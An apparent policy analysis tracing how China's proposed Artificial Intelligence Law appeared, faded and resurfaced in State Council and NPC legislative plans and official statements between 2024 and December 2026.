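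Like some reporters the year before, the law firm Akin Gump mistakenly wrote that the State Council would submit the draft for review that year (*China's Legislative Plan for AI Law*, 2024). That is true only of scheduled bills. The firm also wrote that the draft was "not available to the public", which implies that a text existed, but the entry does not show that anyone had written one.

The Standing Committee had released its own plan a day earlier. Its 2023 plan had left AI out. *全国人大常委会2024年度立法工作计划* (2024) listed AI at the end of the backup projects, as a subject rather than a bill. The relevant bodies were to press ahead with research and drafting on several matters, including 人工智能健康发展 ("the healthy development of artificial intelligence"), and the Standing Committee would arrange a review 视情 ("as circumstances allow"). NPC Observer (2024) counted 23 titled backup projects and treated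 AI as an addition to them.

The State Council named a bill in the same week that the legislature named only a topic. The legislature took its wording for that topic from its five-year plan, and the State Council adopted the same wording a year later.

### Wang Hongyu's outline of the law

On 11 July 2024 Wang Hongyu spoke about the law at an internet law conference in Beijing. He headed the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, the Standing Committee's permanent legal staff. The newsletter Geopolitechs (2024) published an account based on its author's transcript. The author reasoned that Wang would have needed the commission's approval to speak, so he was in effect speaking for it. That is plausible, but the author also describes the commission as responsible for drafting the law. The State Council had listed the bill as one of its own.

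Wang wanted to start with existing law. Legal or judicial interpretation could settle some pressing questions, such as whether training a large model on protected works counts as fair use. The State Council or local governments could make rules for particular applications, as China had already done for self-driving vehicles. Where industry faced urgent problems, he favoured amending existing laws or passing short new ones quickly, which Chinese officials call "small, fast and nimble" (小快灵) laws.

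A general AI law would then cover the basic questions common to the whole field. Wang thought risk classification, company qualifications and the allocation of liability needed different rules in different settings. The general law would also have to fit with China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and serious abuses of AI might require changes to criminal law. Such a law could contain much less than the scholars' drafts.

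Wang also warned against exaggerating the risks, arguing that too much emphasis on safety could stall the technology and cause China to lose its competitive position. His principle was that "not developing is the greatest insecurity" (不发展就是最大的不安全). He cited Britain's "Red Flag Act" of 1865, which required a person carrying a red flag to walk ahead of self-propelled road vehicles, as an example of how a law can hold back an industry.

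Geopolitechs concluded that China would not enact an AI law for "at least the next 2-3 years", which meant mid-2026 at the earliest. It expected technical standards to matter more to companies in the meantime than a law of vague principles would. The timing forecast has been right so far.

### 2025: the title disappears

The State Council's next plan, *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), does not include a draft AI Law among its 16 scheduled bills or 25 reserve bills. Its only remaining reference to AI legislation is a sentence at the end of the paragraph on science, education and culture: 推进人工智能健康发展立法工作, "advance legislative work on the healthy development of artificial intelligence". The annex, which lists the projects and names the drafters of the scheduled ones, does not mention AI. The State Council marked the published text as abridged, so the full version may contain more.

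In 2024 the State Council was preparing to submit a bill to the legislature. In 2025 it committed only to "legislative work", without naming a bill or saying what the work would produce. The research firm Trivium China wrote in *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder", which is accurate but understates the change.

The Trademark Law revision was on the reserve list with the AI Law in 2024 but, unlike the AI Law, it advanced. The State Council made it a scheduled bill in 2025, with the intellectual property office as drafter, and the legislature's 2026 plan lists it among bills already under review.

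The legislature showed no sign of progress on AI either. NPC delegates can propose bills, and they repeatedly proposed an AI law. The legislature's committees report on such proposals at the end of each year. Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* found no meaningful news of the AI Law in the reports for 2025.

### What "comprehensive legislation" means

The State Council and the Standing Committee both released their 2026 plans on 11 May, as Xinhua reported in *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026). The State Council now promised to 加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法, "speed up comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence". It also promised to speed up legislation on what it called the common elements of AI, such as data, computing power, algorithms and supply chains, and on important applications.

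The legislature had hardly changed its wording since 2024. In its 2026 plan, the NPC Standing Committee again put the "healthy development of artificial intelligence" at the end of the backup projects, this time next to online violence and support for agriculture, to be reviewed as circumstances allowed. In *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean*, Phoebe Zhang of the *South China Morning Post* describes this as the third listing in a row, after those in 2024 and 2025.

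The new element is therefore in the State Council's plan. "Comprehensive" distinguishes this project from the separate measures on data, algorithms and particular uses, so the State Council evidently wanted legislation that covers AI as a whole, and wanted it sooner. But the plan still doesn't name an AI bill. China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), a translation of the project list, contains 14 scheduled bills and 28 reserve bills, none on AI, and the administrative regulations it lists don't include a general AI regulation.

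Zhang's article opens with the claim that China had "confirmed for the first time" that it was drawing up a "comprehensive law", which overstates what happened. The State Council had already named an AI law in two earlier plans, and the 2026 plan uses the term 立法, which means legislation or lawmaking in general and can include administrative regulations. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) uses "comprehensive AI legislation", which is faithful to the Chinese.

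Two other projects that began without a title show how differently such entries can turn out:

- **Finance.** In 2024 the legislature listed research on a comprehensive law on finance in the same sentence as AI, using the more definite word 法律 ("law"). In 2025 the State Council scheduled a Financial Law with four agencies as drafters, and by November 2026 the bill was on the Standing Committee's agenda.
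- **Outbound investment.** In 2025 the State Council promised to advance legislation on investment abroad, in almost the same words as its sentence on AI. In 2026 this became an administrative regulation, with three government departments as drafters.

A single statute is still the most natural reading of "comprehensive legislation", but the wording would also allow an administrative regulation.

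Officials' statements were less definite than the plan's wording. In March 2026, according to Caixin, the justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up *research* on legislation for AI and other fields. In its annual report that month, the Standing Committee likewise said it would "strengthen research" on AI legislation, but "advance the formulation" of laws on finance and state-owned assets, China Daily reported. On 27 May, two weeks after the State Council's plan came out, the vice-minister of justice, Wu Zeng, repeated its sentence on AI with one addition: the government would speed up "research on and advancement of" (研究推进) comprehensive legislation, according to CCTV News. The Ministry of Justice oversees the plan, so the ministry's wording probably reflects an early stage of work.

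Either body could still take up an AI bill without listing it first. Both 2026 plans allow unlisted projects that help develop "new productive forces", the Party's term for growth based on advanced technology. The equivalent clause in the State Council's 2025 plan did not mention this purpose.

### Why there was still no bill

Wang's speech points to industrial policy and competition with the United States. He compared the Chinese, American and European approaches to AI law, referred several times to "major power competition", and said that China should not blindly follow other countries. These concerns are a reason to avoid a strict law, so they probably explain the caution about what the law should contain better than they explain the absence of a bill. Wang himself wanted legislation to strengthen Chinese industry, and the scholars' draft of March 2024 had shown what such a law could look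 like.

Another possibility is that the government was fairly satisfied with narrow rules. Two legal scholars argued for such rules in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*, an interview Legal Daily published in July 2026. Dai Xin of Peking University said that regulators had developed reusable tools from their experience with social media, online games and e-commerce. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said that the rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI had dealt with new problems promptly, and that the legislature had since added AI provisions to the Cybersecurity Law. He thought rules for separate fields could be more precise because industries use AI so differently, and that a law that tried to cover everything might end up as a set of empty principles.

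Zhi acknowledged one limit of narrow rules, however. He wanted the requirements on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment to move, when the time was right, from departmental rules to higher-ranking law, which would give them more authority. The lawyer Zeng Lin described a similar problem in *Procuratorate Daily*'s *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026). The 2023 rules on generative AI forbid companies to infringe intellectual property when they train models. But because these are departmental rules, a court can use them only to help decide how much care a company should have taken, not to settle whether the training infringed copyright. Zeng proposed revising the Copyright Law and issuing judicial interpretations and guiding cases. Her example shows the need for higher-ranking rules, but not necessarily for a general AI law.

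Zhi's own explanation was that the subject was not ripe. China's approach, he said, was to legislate for separate fields first and pass a unified AI law "when conditions are in place". He named three conditions:

1. Lawmakers must understand how AI develops.
2. They must know its applications and the practice of the industry well enough to decide what to regulate and how strictly.
3. They must have a firm grasp of the existing AI rules and how regulators apply them.

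Experience will help with the last two. The first could postpone the law indefinitely, because the technology keeps changing and Zhi gave no test for when lawmakers would know enough. His priorities for the next three to five years included data, liability and international cooperation, but not a unified law.

Experts interviewed by *Procuratorate Daily* described the difficulty as the Collingridge dilemma, an idea from the philosophy of technology. A government can easily change a technology's course early on, when it cannot yet foresee the harm, but by the time the harm is clear, intervention is difficult. Zhi's conditions guard against legislating too early, at the risk of acting too late. The newspaper reported a rough consensus among scholars that China should neither expect one all-embracing law in a single step nor let the technology develop unchecked.

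The official emphasis on research in the spring of 2026 fits Zhi's explanation best. It would also fit a disagreement among ministries about who should be in charge, since the State Council had never publicly named a drafter. In its 2025 plan, the State Council told the Ministry of Justice to take major disputes over bills to a higher level so that they would not drag on. But that instruction applied to bills in general, and there is no public evidence of such a dispute over the AI Law.

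### July to December 2026

The title "Artificial Intelligence Law" (人工智能法) returned on 31 July 2026, when Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning agency, said the commission would speed up the law's legislative process, as *Securities Times* reported in *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. He said this at the end of a list of measures to support the industry, after announcing that Chinese models had passed ten billion downloads worldwide. According to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, he also wanted a plan for governing AI with Chinese characteristics and a response to AI's effects on the economy and jobs. His remark is the clearest official sign since 2024 that the government still had a law in mind, but he gave no date, and neither report says who was drafting the text.

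On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, another official of the commission, said China would speed up "foundational and comprehensive legislation" (基础性综合性立法) on AI and build the main framework of a system of AI laws and regulations, Caixin reported. She added "foundational" to the plan's wording and, like the State Council in May, listed legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications separately. The added word makes a general statute with narrower rules around it more likely, an arrangement similar to the one Wang Hongyu described in 2024.

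Wang Ruomeng also spoke more readily about danger than Wang Hongyu had. In Sina Finance's *国家发改委* (2026), she mentioned several AI safety incidents around the world that year and said a Chinese model had helped respond to one international emergency. She argued that no company or country could solve the problem alone. She proposed international measures: shared safety standards, risk warnings, and cooperation on reporting vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. But she did not present the incidents as a reason for a domestic law.

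The Standing Committee did not take up an AI bill in either of its late 2026 sessions. The agenda for 25 to 28 August, published by Xinhua, listed ten bills and an extradition treaty with Hungary. The only AI item on the agenda for 2 to 6 November, given in Legal Daily's *决定十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议11月2日至6日在京举行* (2026), was the agreement on a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xinhua reported that the November session also amended 15 laws in a single decision. The legislature can use this quick procedure to make small changes to existing laws, but not to create a new one.

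In early December 2026, neither an official draft of the AI Law nor an agenda for a December session was public. The previous two agendas came out only seven and eleven days before their sessions, so the missing agenda means little. The legislature's plan for 2027 should receive provisional approval in December, and the State Council published its last three plans in May. The present legislature's term ends in March 2028. Bills have recently taken an average of about ten months from first reading to passage, so at that pace an AI bill would have to reach the Standing Committee by about May 2027 to become law before the term ends.
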